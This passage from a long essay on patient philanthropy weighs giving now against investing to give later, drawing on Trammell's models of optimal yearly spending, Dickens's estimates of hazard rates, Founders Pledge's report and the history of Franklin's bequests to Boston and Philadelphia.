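Mogensen says that how our influence compares with that of past people matters to this decision only as evidence about how it compares with our descendants'. Very distant future times are mostly irrelevant too, because savings are unlikely to last until then. At an annual hazard rate of 1%, a fund has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A thousand years of compound interest can't make up for this, because no fund can outgrow the economy it invests in, and one dollar growing at 5% for that long would be worth tens of millions of times the world's present annual output. MacAskill says that a critical period 1,000 years away gives a reason to save, but this applies only to someone who can make resources last that long.

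Living at an enormously influential time isn't enough to justify spending now either, because the test compares the present's influence only with that of the later date. Suppose a dollar spent today does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent in 1900, and a dollar spent in 30 years will do 500 times as much good as the 1900 dollar. The present is then twice as influential as the later date. But on the illustrative figures, a dollar saved for 30 years does about 1,660 times as much good as the 1900 dollar, so saving is still better than spending now. If the later date were more influential than the present, the case for saving would be even stronger.

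### Giving money away as a form of saving

So far the donor has had two options, funding direct work today or investing in the stock market. The EA Forum reply *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, adds a third by counting grants for research, careers and community-building as investments. A patient donor should make such a grant whenever it offers a better return than the market.

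On the illustrative figures, a grant has to return more than 2.2 units of usable resources after 20 years to beat saving. Cotton-Barratt imagined projects that return ten times the original resources in 20 years or a hundred times in 40, which is about 12% a year. He thought that work on voting systems, education, political discourse or corruption might plausibly achieve such returns, though he offered no measurements. An urgent donor would like these projects less, because they tie up resources that she may need sooner. So a donor's view about the critical time affects which grants she should make, but isn't enough to determine whether she should make any.

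A patient donor would still reject some grants that an urgent donor likes. Cotton-Barratt's deliberately cartoonish example is giving money to the leading AI company to increase its lead, which builds up nothing for later. He thought that a patient longtermist who controlled all the money in effective altruism would probably cut total spending for a few years, because good grants that do build up something for later would be hard to scale up quickly. A patient individual needn't give less, since she can fund only the grants that look best on her view.

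He expected some of these returns to beat the market because fewer people compete for them. Many people want more money, so competition removes the easy profits from financial investments. Far fewer are trying to increase the resources behind any particular set of ideas, so good opportunities can remain. He also judged that longtermism had "vastly outperformed the stock market" over the previous twenty years in the resources it had gathered. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a movement that people still discuss after twenty years probably grew, and its average past return is a poor guide to the return on the next grant.

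Max Daniel raised a subtler problem in the comments on the post. A movement can grow faster than the economy only for a limited time, since at most it can end up controlling everything. Building it now therefore just moves the period of fast growth forward, while a donor who waits earns market returns in the meantime. Daniel also explained why this objection mostly fails, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a movement can grow tenfold over 20 years and then stops growing, and the market returns 5% a year. A donor who starts with one unit of resources has about 27 units after 40 years, whether she builds the movement first and its recruits then invest, or she invests first and builds later. If she needs the resources after only 20 years, building gives her ten units and investing gives her 2.7.

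This works only if the recruits would invest when investing is best. If they never do, the donor who builds first still has ten units after 40 years, while the donor who waits has 27. Daniel compared this to giving cash to poor families, who may buy iron roofs that yield more than the stock market. The gains spread to roof sellers and toolmakers who do not share the donor's aims and will not reinvest for her. For the same reason, he would not fully count AI safety researchers who couldn't move to another problem that turned out to be more important, or new longtermists who would always rather spend than save. Cotton-Barratt agreed that movement-building might have to hit a narrow target. Daniel noted that financial savings have to hit it too, because a fund's future managers may also use the money badly.

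### Saving for a critical time that is near

Urgent longtermists may have reason to save as well. Trammell pointed out in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post that someone who expects critical junctures in the next few decades could invest now and spend more when they arrive. This goes further than the cash reserve Cotton-Barratt had suggested, because an urgent longtermist, like a patient one, could think December 2020 a poor time for any direct work and expect much better chances later in the century. On the same illustrative figures, if a juncture 30 years away were twice as influential as the present, a dollar saved for it would do more than six times as much good as a dollar spent immediately. Cotton-Barratt accepted Trammell's point in principle but would still look first for non-financial investments that produce results in time.

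The date of the critical time can therefore vary independently of how good today's opportunities to build capacity are. The table applies the reasoning above to each combination.

| | Good chances to build capacity now | Poor chances to build capacity now |
|---|---|---|
| Critical time within a few decades | Money: fund training and research that will pay off before then. Labour: study, teach or recruit if the results will come in time. | Money: save for the critical time, or spend at once if it has begun. Labour: do direct work, or earn money to save. |
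| Critical time later | Money: fund slow, broad work such as better education and government. Labour: build institutions and movements that will outlast one's career. | Money: invest it for successors. Labour: earn money to save, or look for better ways to build capacity. |

Unlike money, labour cannot be saved directly, so a person who wants to help later has to turn this year's work into skills, savings, knowledge or other people's commitment. MacAskill observes that nobody finds it strange when an 18-year-old spends four years at a good university in order to do more good afterwards, though many people find it strange to save donations for the same purpose.

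For labour, the test depends mainly on how much time the training leaves for work before the critical time. Suppose the graduate considering a five-year doctorate does nothing useful while studying, and that only work done before the critical time counts, with each year counting equally. If the critical time is seven years away, the doctorate leaves him two years of work instead of seven, so it must make him 3.5 times as useful to break even. If the critical time is 30 years away, the doctorate need only make him 1.2 times as useful.

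People most often overlook the combination in the top right of the table. Forethought's recent *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* considers this combination, in which donors hold money for a critical period that may be close, but finds the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

### What counts as investment?

All of this depends on a distinction between direct work and investment that, Mogensen argues, MacAskill never draws clearly. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, so Mogensen wonders whether spending money to recruit them, or making existing altruists more influential, would count too. MacAskill also treats the chance to shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible exception to his claim that people in 1600 had worse opportunities for direct work. It isn't obvious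 why persuading people to abolish judicial torture would then be direct work while persuading them to become altruists would be investment.

Longtermists can't use the natural definition of investment, which is using resources for a distant benefit rather than an immediate one. They do everything for the sake of distant benefits, so all their work would count as investment, and they could settle the choice between investment and direct work without looking at any evidence.

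Mogensen adds that MacAskill's historical argument compares how much good direct work can do at different times, whereas a donor needs to compare direct work with investment today. If the value of both had always risen together and stayed equal, the upward trend would be no reason to save. The break-even test makes the comparison Mogensen wants and shows that his example is a rather special case. If direct work becomes more effective each year and savings are also expected to grow, saving must do more good than spending. The two can stay equal only if the hazard rate exceeds the return, so that savings are expected to shrink. That may well have been true for a saver in 1600, but it is less likely for one with a diversified fund today.

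Several people tried to improve the distinction in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post. Todd divided the uses of resources into work on the problem itself, spending that increases the resources and knowledge of like-minded people, and investment in financial assets or career capital. Cotton-Barratt replied that a doctorate counts as career capital if Alice pays for it from her savings, but seems to count as spending on like-minded people if he gives her a scholarship for the same reasons. He preferred to give each activity two scores, one for how much it adds to the longtermist community's resources and one for its progress towards other useful goals. Todd agreed that his categories worked better as goals that one activity could serve at the same time.

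In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell described investment as turning resources into more resources next year rather than into good done now. This suggests that the first score should measure how much a strategy increases later resources. Recruitment counts as investment only if the recruits are willing to invest as well as give, since otherwise they may spend everything the following year.

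A usable distinction, then, concerns who makes the next decision, however far away the final benefit is. An activity is investment to the extent that it leaves resources which people who share the donor's aims can later redirect, including by saving them again. It is direct work to the extent that it changes the world without needing such a decision. Preventing a pandemic this year is direct work even if the benefits last a billion years. Abolishing judicial torture is mostly direct work too, and recruiting altruists is mostly investment. Many activities are both, so a donor has to estimate the two parts separately. If a grant does D of direct good and returns G units of redirectable resources after T years, allowing for losses on the way, it beats saving when

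D + G × I(T) > e^((r−h)T) × I(T).

Suppose a date 30 years from now is as influential as the present, with I set to 1 for both. Saving is then worth 3.3. A training grant that does 0.5 of direct good and returns three units of resources is worth 3.5, so the donor should make the grant. If half of the trainees leave for unrelated jobs, the grant is worth only 2, and she should save instead.

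## How fast should a patient funder spend?

The break-even test compares spending a small sum at one of two dates. A foundation large enough to face diminishing returns must instead decide how much to spend each year. The economic analysis of that decision starts with why a funder should gain by waiting at all.

### Impatience and the interest rate

At a 2013 event in Berkeley, Robin Hanson recommended that donors invest their money and give it away shortly before they die. According to *Efficient Charity Donation*, a blog post about the event, he reasoned that investment returns had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. Invested money would therefore grow faster than the benefits of a gift made today, which would grow only as fast as the economy. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good, also spoke at the event and thought that the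 cheapest ways of helping get used up. His example, in Scott Alexander's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013), was childhood vaccination, the best buy in the 1960s. About 80% of children now receive vaccines, and the rest are very hard to reach.

After the event, Hanson decided that his condition had been too strict. In *If More Now, Less Later* he argued that returns need not exceed growth, and that any positive real interest rate is enough to justify saving if people will need help as badly later as they do now. A person who saves a dollar gives up things that might also have helped her later, such as medicine or training. She must therefore expect the savings to help her later self more than those purchases would, or she would be giving up today's spending for nothing. The same applies to the people a donor wants to help, unless they save nothing and borrow as much as they can.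 Hanson accepted that a donor should give now if the world is running out of people in need, or if need or danger is unusually high now.

His condition that need be just as strong later is hard to meet, because people have been getting richer. Trammell's version of the argument doesn't need it. In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, he split the interest rate into two parts. One compensates investors because a dollar will be worth less to them when they are richer, and the other compensates them for their impatience. Suppose that people become 2% richer each year and that γ, the strength of diminishing returns, is 1.5 for their own consumption. An extra dollar then loses about 3% of its value to them each year. If investors still demand a return of 5%, the other 2 percentage points reflect pure time preference, and a funder who has none gains 2% for every year she waits. If everyone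 were perfectly patient, the interest rate would still be positive, at 3%, but she would gain nothing by waiting.

Trammell worked through an extreme case. Suppose that global poverty disappears, that the typical investor in a rich country gets 2% richer every year, and that a fund earns 4.4%. After 279 years, the investor is about 250 times as rich as today and the fund is about 165,000 times as large. On his assumptions, handing the fund to those investors would then do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. He used this example to show that even a very bad use of the money eventually does more good than giving now if the fund keeps growing faster than the investors' wealth, not to recommend it. The calculation gives no extra weight to the badly off, and it assumes that money still adds something to the welfare of people far richer than anyone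 yet observed.

As Trammell acknowledged, part of the return on shares compensates investors for taking risk rather than for their impatience. A funder who is as risk-averse as other investors can't count that part as a gain.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises a different objection, that recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people and they put it in an index fund returning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. If they would rather spend the money, a donor who invests it for them seems to be overruling their judgement about what is good for them. This is a good objection to making today's poor wait for their own benefit. It has less force against a patient funder, because the people who benefit in a century are not the people who go without today. Trammell thought that how people discount their descendants'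 welfare might matter even more than how they discount their own.

GiveWell's staff had also argued that the effects of curing or educating someone compound faster than the economy grows. Trammell doubted this could last. If a school's benefits had compounded faster than the interest rate for centuries, they would by now dominate the economy of the region around it. A person whose income rises by half after treatment spends most of the extra money and invests a little, as other people do. The gift's benefits may grow faster than the stock market for a few years, but a fund that reinvests all its returns will eventually overtake them.

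### The best yearly share

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, starts from a standard economic result about a household living off its savings. Here, the funder has a fixed budget that earns a return of r a year. The good done by spending follows the formula from his 2020 model, with the scale factor s held constant. The funder discounts later good at a rate δ, which can include the hazard rate as well as pure time preference, because a 1% hazard rate reduces the expected value of later spending as much as a 1% preference for the present.

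The best plan leaves nothing to gain from moving a dollar between years. Holding a dollar back for a year earns r but costs δ. It also costs γ times the growth rate of spending, because each dollar does less good in a year when the funder is already spending more. These effects cancel out when spending grows at (r − δ)/γ a year. If the funder spends a constant share α of the fund, then the fund and the spending both grow at r − α. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

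α = r − (r − δ)/γ = (rγ − r + δ)/γ.

With a return of 5% and γ at 1.5, a funder with δ at 0.5% should spend (7.5% − 5% + 0.5%)/1.5, which is 2% a year. If δ is 2%, the share rises to 3%. The table gives the best share for a wider range of values, with the return still at 5%.

| Discount rate δ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.75% |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
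| 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The share is small because unspent money keeps growing, and a patient funder values what that money will do later almost as much as what it could do now. A $10 million fund that spends 2% a year starts at $200,000, and its spending grows by 3% a year. A fund of the same size that spends 3% starts at $300,000, and its spending grows by 2% a year. The first, more patient fund spends less for about 40 years and more every year after that. By year 100, it spends about $4 million a year, compared with $2.2 million for the other.

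Diminishing returns stop the share spent each year from falling to zero. The first dollars spent in any year go to that year's best opportunities, so spending nothing in a year wastes them. Even a funder with δ at zero should spend 1.7% a year if γ is 1.5. But if returns diminish slowly enough, no best plan exists. With γ at 0.8 and a return of 5%, a funder with δ below 1% can always do better by spending more slowly, but never spending is the worst plan.

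When γ is 1, the best share to spend each year equals the discount rate, whatever the interest rate. Trammell used this as a rule of thumb in the interview. He estimated very roughly that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year in 2020, which would be right for a discount rate of 5%. He thought that discount rate rather high, though he saw some force in the arguments that the present is important. The assets counted should include the present value of money that people have pledged but not yet earned. For the same reason, he thought the common practice of giving a fixed percentage of one's income each year is almost certainly wrong. A donor who thinks her cause is spending too slowly should give sooner, and one who thinks it is spending too quickly should save.

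Spending the wrong share of the budget each year can be as bad as losing most of the budget. By a formula in Trammell's 2024 paper, if a sole funder's best share is 2% (with δ at 0.5% and γ at 1.5), having to spend 3% is as bad as losing 16% of the budget, and having to spend 5% is as bad as losing 84%.

### A less patient partner

Few causes have only one funder, and funders differ in their patience. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruists in which 44% of the 377 people who answered reported no pure time preference and 10% a rate of at least 5% a year. His model has two funders who support the same public good and differ only in their budgets and discount rates. Each cares about total spending on the good, not about who pays.

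In the model's simplest equilibrium, even a slight difference in patience means that the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder spends nothing until then. Each wants total spending to grow at its own rate of (r − δ)/γ, and the patient funder's rate is higher. Total spending can't grow at both rates, so if both were giving at once, at least one would gain by moving money, the impatient one to earlier years or the patient one to later years. They stop moving money only when their spending no longer overlaps.

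Suppose that γ is 1, that the impatient foundation has $90 million and a discount rate of 4%, and that the patient one has $10 million and a rate of 0.5%. Since γ is 1, each foundation's best share when alone equals its discount rate. If both commit to their plans at the same time, the patient foundation starts spending after

t = ln(1 + (90 × 4%)/(10 × 0.5%)) / 4% = ln(73)/0.04,

or about 107 years. With a return of 5%, the impatient foundation spends about $3.7 million in the first year and $10.7 million in the last. By then the patient foundation has about $2.1 billion, and it takes over at the same $10.7 million a year, which is 0.5% of its fund.

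The impatient foundation can do better if it commits first. It knows that the patient foundation will start spending once the impatient one's money is gone, so it can run its fund down sooner, spending more in the early years it cares about most and leaving more of the later years to its partner. In the formula, this multiplies the ratio of 72 by e^(0.5/4 − 1), or 0.417. The patient foundation then starts spending after ln(31.0)/0.04, or about 86 years. At the handover, total spending drops from about $8.8 million a year to $3.7 million. The patient foundation would prefer to avoid this drop, but it cannot credibly threaten to withhold its money after its partner has run out.

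The patient foundation's wait depends heavily on its share of the money. With the same discount rates, the dates are as follows.

| Patient foundation's share of the money | Start if both commit at once | Start if the impatient foundation leads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 years | 37 years |
| 10% | 107 years | 86 years |
| 1% | 167 years | 145 years |

Trammell gave similar figures in a comment on *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current...*. He guessed that if two funders with equal budgets support a narrow cause and one is perfectly patient, the patient one should start spending after about fifty years. For human consumption in general, where nearly everyone else is also a funder, the patient funder might have to wait a thousand years, until it owned a large fraction of the world's wealth. He added that it would probably never reach that point, but that waiting would still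 maximise expected welfare. This recommendation is uncomfortable because nearly all of the expected value comes from the unlikely case in which the fund survives.

Real foundations can watch each other and change their plans. When Trammell allows for this, there is still an equilibrium in which spending never overlaps, with the same dates as when the impatient foundation leads, but it is no longer the only one. The two foundations can also sustain any feasible arrangement they both prefer, because each can threaten to return to the uncooperative plan if the other cheats. For example, they could agree to smooth out the drop at the handover. Trammell suggested another way to cooperate in his 2020 paper, where the patient funder invests until it is rich enough to subsidise later spending by its less patient partners. In the interview, his example was a promise to match whatever others spend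 on a cause in 20 years' time.

A small donor's choice of when to give may have little effect on when money reaches the cause. Trammell thought it likely that Open Philanthropy would, on average, spend a dollar more than it otherwise would for each dollar that listeners to the podcast saved, and a dollar less for each dollar they spent.

### Compulsory payout

Many governments regulate how fast funders spend. American foundations have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later, face no such minimum. They held almost $150 billion in the United States by 2020. In June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which would have imposed payout requirements on these funds too.

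In Trammell's model, as a patient funder's share of the money for a cause approaches zero, the harm from a compulsory minimum payout approaches the harm from losing its whole budget. A spending cap never harms an impatient funder this much, however small the funder is. A small patient fund is valuable mainly because it can spend in distant years when its partners will spend nothing, and a payout rule makes it spend most of its money while they are still funding the cause.

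With a 4% minimum in the earlier example, both foundations spend 4% of their funds every year, forever, which is exactly what the impatient one would choose if it owned all $100 million. The patient foundation might as well have given its money to the impatient one. The paper's formulas imply that the patient foundation would prefer one cent without the rule to $10 million with it, although it would have to invest the cent for about 600 years before spending any of it. No real foundation should believe this, because the result depends on a 5% return and constant hazards lasting for centuries. It is much better evidence of the direction of the rule's effect than of its size. The rule would also cost a patient funder working alone about 99% of its budget in this example.

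Trammell reports that people who favour such rules often criticise donor-advised funds as an unjustifiable withholding of charitable money, or even as a form of tax evasion. Contributions to the funds have grown much faster than charitable giving as a whole, and payouts have not kept up. Donors get their tax relief when they contribute, so the public loses the tax revenue years before any charity benefits.

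Another complaint is that patient funds could gain too much power. In 1961 *The New York Times* reported fears that trusts set up to accumulate for centuries would "shatter the nation's financial structure". Trammell suggests that a 5% minimum payout might make sense as a way to prevent this. If capital earns 7% a year and the economy grows at 2%, a foundation that pays out 5% grows no faster than the economy. The concern has become more pressing as private fortunes have grown. Bridgespan's *Slow Philanthropy* puts the wealth of the richest 0.1% of Americans above the annual output of every country except the United States and China.

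Some critics have relied on discounting instead. Klausner (2003) discusses an argument by authors from the consultancy McKinsey that discounts later grants as an investor discounts later income. In his example, a foundation pays out $50 in its first year and $257 in its fiftieth because its assets keep growing. He remarks that if the argument were right, the Gates Foundation might need to reassess its AIDS strategy. The argument is weak even on its own terms, because a funder who discounts at the rate her investments earn should be indifferent between spending a dollar now and spending its proceeds later. She needs some further reason to hurry. People also apply the argument inconsistently. MacAskill observes that few would want Stanford or Harvard to spend down their endowments over the next few decades.

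The complaint about withholding is stronger, and Trammell's model can't be used to rebut it, because it assumes that both funders will eventually spend everything on the public good. For many years, a donor who enjoys controlling a charitable account and never gets round to giving looks just like a patient philanthropist. Trammell hopes that voters will look more kindly on slow funds once they see that patience could explain the delay, but this doesn't show how many slow funds are actually being patient. The model does give a good reason to design the rules carefully. A legislature that wanted to stop indefinite delay could require a fund to publish a spending plan, or have its charitable purpose enforced in court, which would burden patient funders much less than a uniform yearly minimum.

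### Changing returns and opportunities

Trammell's formulas assume a constant, risk-free return. The return might well fall, partly because patient investors would come to own more of the world's capital and push interest rates down. When γ is above 1, a funder should respond to a lower return by spending more slowly, because each saved dollar will buy less in later years and the funder has to leave more dollars for them. With γ at 1.5 and δ at 0.5%, a fall in the return from 5% to 2% lowers the best share to spend from 2% to 1%.

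Including every hazard in δ also ignores a difference between kinds of loss. Extinction ends the need for the money, so a funder can reasonably give no weight to the years after it, but the need remains if a government seizes the fund. If γ is 1 or more, the formula counts a year with no spending as infinitely bad, and a sole funder would do almost anything to avoid a small chance of it. The formula is therefore safer for a funder whose cause will have other supporters if its own money disappears. In the comments on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a defender of including every hazard in δ calls the assumption unrealistic but necessary for an exact solution.

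The models with two funders also assume that a dollar in a given budget does the same good whenever a funder spends it. *The best reason to give later*, a 2013 essay by Paul Christiano, predicts that opportunities will improve quickly, because researchers have rigorously assessed only a very small fraction of them. Hassenfeld expected the best opportunities to disappear. A steady trend in either direction is easy to add to the formula. If opportunities improve by 1% a year, the funder should subtract that from δ, and the share in the main example falls from 2% to 1.3%. If they get worse by 3% a year, the share doubles to 4%. Reasonable disagreements about the trend therefore change the answer more than most disagreements about pure time preference do.

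Nobody has a good estimate of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, and *A simple case for patient philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of it. Trammell's 2024 paper considers spending with delayed or permanent benefits, including the prevention of extinction. He finds that under broad conditions the patient funder still prefers to spend later than the impatient one does. This finding covers only which of them spends later. If a dollar reduces the risk of extinction by more today than it could after years of growth, both funders should spend it today.

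Real budgets also change over time. Foundations receive new donations, and often can't borrow against those they expect. An impatient funder that relies on such income can't run its budget down early, so it loses the advantage of moving first. It also loses this advantage if it doubts that the patient funder will ever pay, or cares only about its own contributions. In the running example, if the impatient foundation spends 4% of its money every year, the patient one waits about 104 years and then adds to its partner's spending instead of replacing it. The patient foundation would start at once only if it held more than 87.5% of their combined money. The model leaves out the effect that patience could have on donations. A foundation that does nothing visible for a century may find it hard to attract donors.

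Finally, the formulas contain no critical date. Trammell accepted that some moments call for much faster spending, but he didn't think severity alone made a moment critical. When COVID-19 arrived, he thought patient funders should probably keep waiting, because most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He wanted them to hold their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to prepare properly for the next pandemic.

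He treated AI differently. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is likely within about a decade, funders have an important and brief opportunity that they should not miss. But he added that AI might also raise the return on capital and make it easier to keep an institution faithful to its purpose, which would favour saving. He found the balance unclear if AI was further away. A constant δ can't represent a danger concentrated in a particular decade, so a funder who expects one needs a model in which the best share to spend changes as the date approaches.

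## Do saved resources survive and keep their purpose?

For a funder with no pure time preference, the discount rate in the spending formula is mostly a hazard rate. How slowly she should spend therefore depends on how often people lose money they have saved or see it diverted to another purpose. The evidence is thin. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, Michael Dickens pieced together a figure from forecasts, stock-market history and a few surveys, and called his answers "extremely preliminary guesses".

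### The parts of the hazard rate

Dickens first converted other people's estimates of the risk of human extinction into yearly rates. A 2015 report put the risk from causes other than AI at 0.13% over a century, or about 0.0013% a year. At the high end, people surveyed at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks gave extinction a 19% chance by 2100, or about 0.26% a year.

Dickens treated AI separately because it could make savings worthless without killing anyone, by making the world so rich that nobody needs donations. Surveys of AI experts implied a yearly chance of human-level AI between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who then expected it by 2043, implied 3%. Dickens took 3% as his upper bound for the yearly risk to savings, which assumes that human-level AI would always make money useless. He thought it more likely that an AI could put the savings to good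 use. On the same extreme assumption, a donor who thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years would face a yearly risk of nearly 7%.

The estimate for seizure comes from a study of stock markets in 23 countries between 1900 and 2018. Only Russia and China expropriated investors nationwide, both after communist revolutions, which gives a rate of 0.05% a year when countries are weighted by market size. Dickens doubled this to allow for governments that single out particular people or institutions. He left out partial seizures, such as the US government's forced purchase of citizens' gold at below-market prices. A reader objected that a given chance of losing everything is about as bad as twice that chance of losing half. That is right for a small donor who doesn't face diminishing returns. A donor can instead subtract partial losses from her expected return. But the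 past returns of a stock index would not reflect a levy aimed at charitable funds, so if she relies on those returns, she has to subtract the levy herself. A tax of 1% of assets a year would cost her as much as a 1% hazard rate.

Dickens used Trammell's figure of 0.5% a year for value drift in institutions. That figure also covers seizure, because it is often impossible to tell whether outsiders seized an old institution or its own leaders lost interest in its purpose. Dickens does not list mismanagement or fraud separately.

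He put the total for an institution at 0.5% to 2.3%, although the upper ends of his ranges add up to 3.75%. Using 1.8% for AI and assuming that this already covers extinction gives roughly 2.3%.

The table adds the parts one at a time for a dollar saved for 30 years at a 5% return. It uses the high end of Dickens's ranges, his doubled figure for seizure, and an illustrative 0.5% for mismanagement and fraud. The last column gives the expected value, which includes the chance of ending up with nothing.

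| Hazard added | Yearly rate | Running total | Expected value of $1 after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $4.48 |
| Extinction | 0.2% | 0.2% | $4.22 |
| Seizure | 0.1% | 0.3% | $4.10 |
| Institutional value drift | 0.5% | 0.8% | $3.53 |
| Mismanagement and fraud | 0.5% | 1.3% | $3.03 |
| AI that makes money useless | 3% | 4.3% | $1.23 |

The first four hazards together remove about a third of the value of waiting, and AI removes more than half of what remains. Without the AI hazard, spending now is better only if the present is more than three times as influential as the date 30 years away. Including AI lowers that threshold to 1.23 times. If the donor keeps the money in her own name and has the 10% yearly drift that Dickens estimated for individuals, her total hazard rate rises to 13.8% and the value of a saved dollar falls to about seven cents.

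Uncertainty about the hazard rate favours saving. Suppose a donor thinks her fund's rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%. If she uses the average, 5.25%, she will put the fund's chance of lasting a century at about 0.5%. The correct figure is about 30%, because the fund has a 61% chance of lasting at the lower rate and almost none at the higher. But this means that nearly all the cases in which the fund survives are ones where the world turned out to be safe, and a fund meant for emergencies may be less needed there.

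The rates are also unlikely to stay constant for centuries. Dickens pointed out that with an extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 10,000 years. Either the present risk is lower or it will fall. He thought value drift would probably be the largest hazard in the long run, though it might also decline, since institutions that keep their purpose tend to gain wealth and power relative to those that don't. In a follow-up essay, *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, he tried to work out the right rate from the rates ordinary investors use, and concluded it couldn't be done.

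### Founders Pledge's ten-year model

Founders Pledge, a London charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, studied the same question because it was considering starting a long-term fund. In preliminary estimates, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who led the work, put the chance of losing the assets at between 0.1% and about 4% a year. The lower figure comes from Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.2% a year, which Hoeijmakers halved for money invested now because most of that risk comes from future technologies. The upper figure is the share of American non-profits that close each year. He also estimated value drift at 2% a year for a committed donor who hands the money to a well-designed institution. One reader objected that he had only doubled the lower figure to allow for lesser catastrophes, though many more disasters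 could wipe out a fund than could wipe out humanity.

The finished study, Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), models a donor, Mary, who can give $1 million now or in ten years. It multiplies the financial return, the chance that the money still goes to highly effective projects (which it calls persistence), and the change in how much good the best projects do per dollar. The estimates of the first factor come from historical returns, and those of the third mainly from a survey of experts. In the model, waiting does nine times as much good as giving now, on average. It has a 70% chance of doing more good, and the 90% range runs from a tenth as much to almost 40 times as much.

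Persistence had the least influence of the three factors. This is unsurprising over ten years, because an annual drift rate of 2% reduces expected value by only 18%, while many of the experts thought that research might make the best projects more than ten times as cost-effective. Over a century, the same rate would leave a fund with less than a one in seven chance of keeping its purpose, so the finding offers little reassurance to anyone planning for 2120.

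Founders Pledge also thought that good design could remove most of the risk. A fund could bind itself legally to give only to charity, and it could be legally separate from Founders Pledge so that it would survive if Founders Pledge failed. The restriction to charity would stop trustees from spending the money on themselves, but it would not stop a later committee from funding opera instead of pandemic prevention, since both are charitable.

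### Franklin's bequests

Benjamin Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia are the best-known test of whether savings can last. According to Founders Pledge, Franklin got the idea from a 1784 parody by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in which a Franklin-like figure leaves money to grow for centuries and then pay for utopian projects. Franklin thanked him and put the idea in his own will.

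Franklin left each city £1,000, which *Ben Franklin’s Gift That Keeps On Giving* puts at roughly $100,000 in 2008 money. The cities were to lend it at 5% interest to young tradesmen. The Boston terms, quoted in Kristen Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, limited the loans to "young married artificers" under 25 and put the town's selectmen and the ministers of its oldest churches in charge. The cities were to spend about three-quarters of the money on public works after 100 years and the rest after 200 years.

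At 5% a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,000 in a century. If a city then spends £100,000 on public works, the remaining £31,000 or so grows to about £4 million in the next century, or $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's day. But according to Founders Pledge, Boston had about $5 million in 1990 and Philadelphia had $2.3 million.

Philadelphia followed Franklin's wishes more closely than Boston did but ended up with less than half as much money. The popular-history site Dusty Old Thing attributes part of the difference to how the cities first invested. Boston's managers placed much of their money with an insurance company, while Philadelphia went on lending to tradesmen, some of whom didn't repay. If both cities spent the same share at the halfway point, a difference in growth of only 0.4 percentage points a year would explain the whole gap.

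Both funds served some public purpose throughout, but people argued about what it should be. Boston took 14 years to agree on how to use its first payout. Its second came due during a state budget crisis, with a deficit of nearly $1 billion over two years, according to the book chapter *Bicentennial*. In Philadelphia, the first payout helped create a science museum, which used a second gift of $850,000 for projects that included an IMAX cinema, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*. The Pennsylvania legislature sent other money to community foundations around the state, according to Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?*. Franklin had put no restrictions on the money after 200 years, so none of this counts as a betrayal. A donor who wants her fund to reduce existential risk in 2226 is asking for much more than he did.

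### Trusts that failed, and trusts nobody remembers

Other long-run trusts did much worse. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to accumulate through the lifetimes of his sons and grandsons. Parliament was alarmed and restricted such trusts in 1800. Thellusson's own trust continued until the 1850s, but by then legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the growth. He wanted to enrich his descendants, not to do good, but legal costs can deplete a charitable fund in the same way.

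In the middle of the twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts that were meant to accumulate for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay the entire cost of Pennsylvania's government. The money survived, but in the 1970s the state's courts ruled the accumulation unreasonable and gave the income to the Unitarian church, which Holdeen had meant to receive only a small part of it.

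We can't estimate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has a full list of past trusts. Successful ones have buildings, archives and anniversary articles, while most failures leave little trace. This survivorship bias could be large. Suppose that founders created 1,000 long-run institutions 200 years ago and that 100 of them survive, which means a true failure rate of about 1.15% a year. If a researcher finds all the survivors but only one in ten of the failures, her list will have 190 institutions, of which 100 survived, and she will estimate a failure rate of 0.32% a year, less than a third of the true rate.

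Trammell's quick look at old foundations is open to this problem. He counted only those that meant to last and had fairly well-defined values, which is the right comparison for a patient fund but makes the sample even smaller. The 4% closure rate for American non-profits is too high for a patient fund, because most of those organisations depend on constant fundraising rather than living off investments. The true rate for a careful fund probably lies between the two, which puts its chance of surviving a century between 2% and 61%.

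### People leave faster than institutions fail

The estimate that individuals in effective altruism drift away at about 10% a year is based on three weak sources. The 45% retention figure came from one person, who found 17 of 38 contacts still involved. With so small a group, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 60%, or a loss of 10% to 21% of members a year. The 60% figure comes from an analysis of the movement's surveys from 2014 to 2018. Those surveys miss people who left before answering one, and people who stop answering may still be involved.

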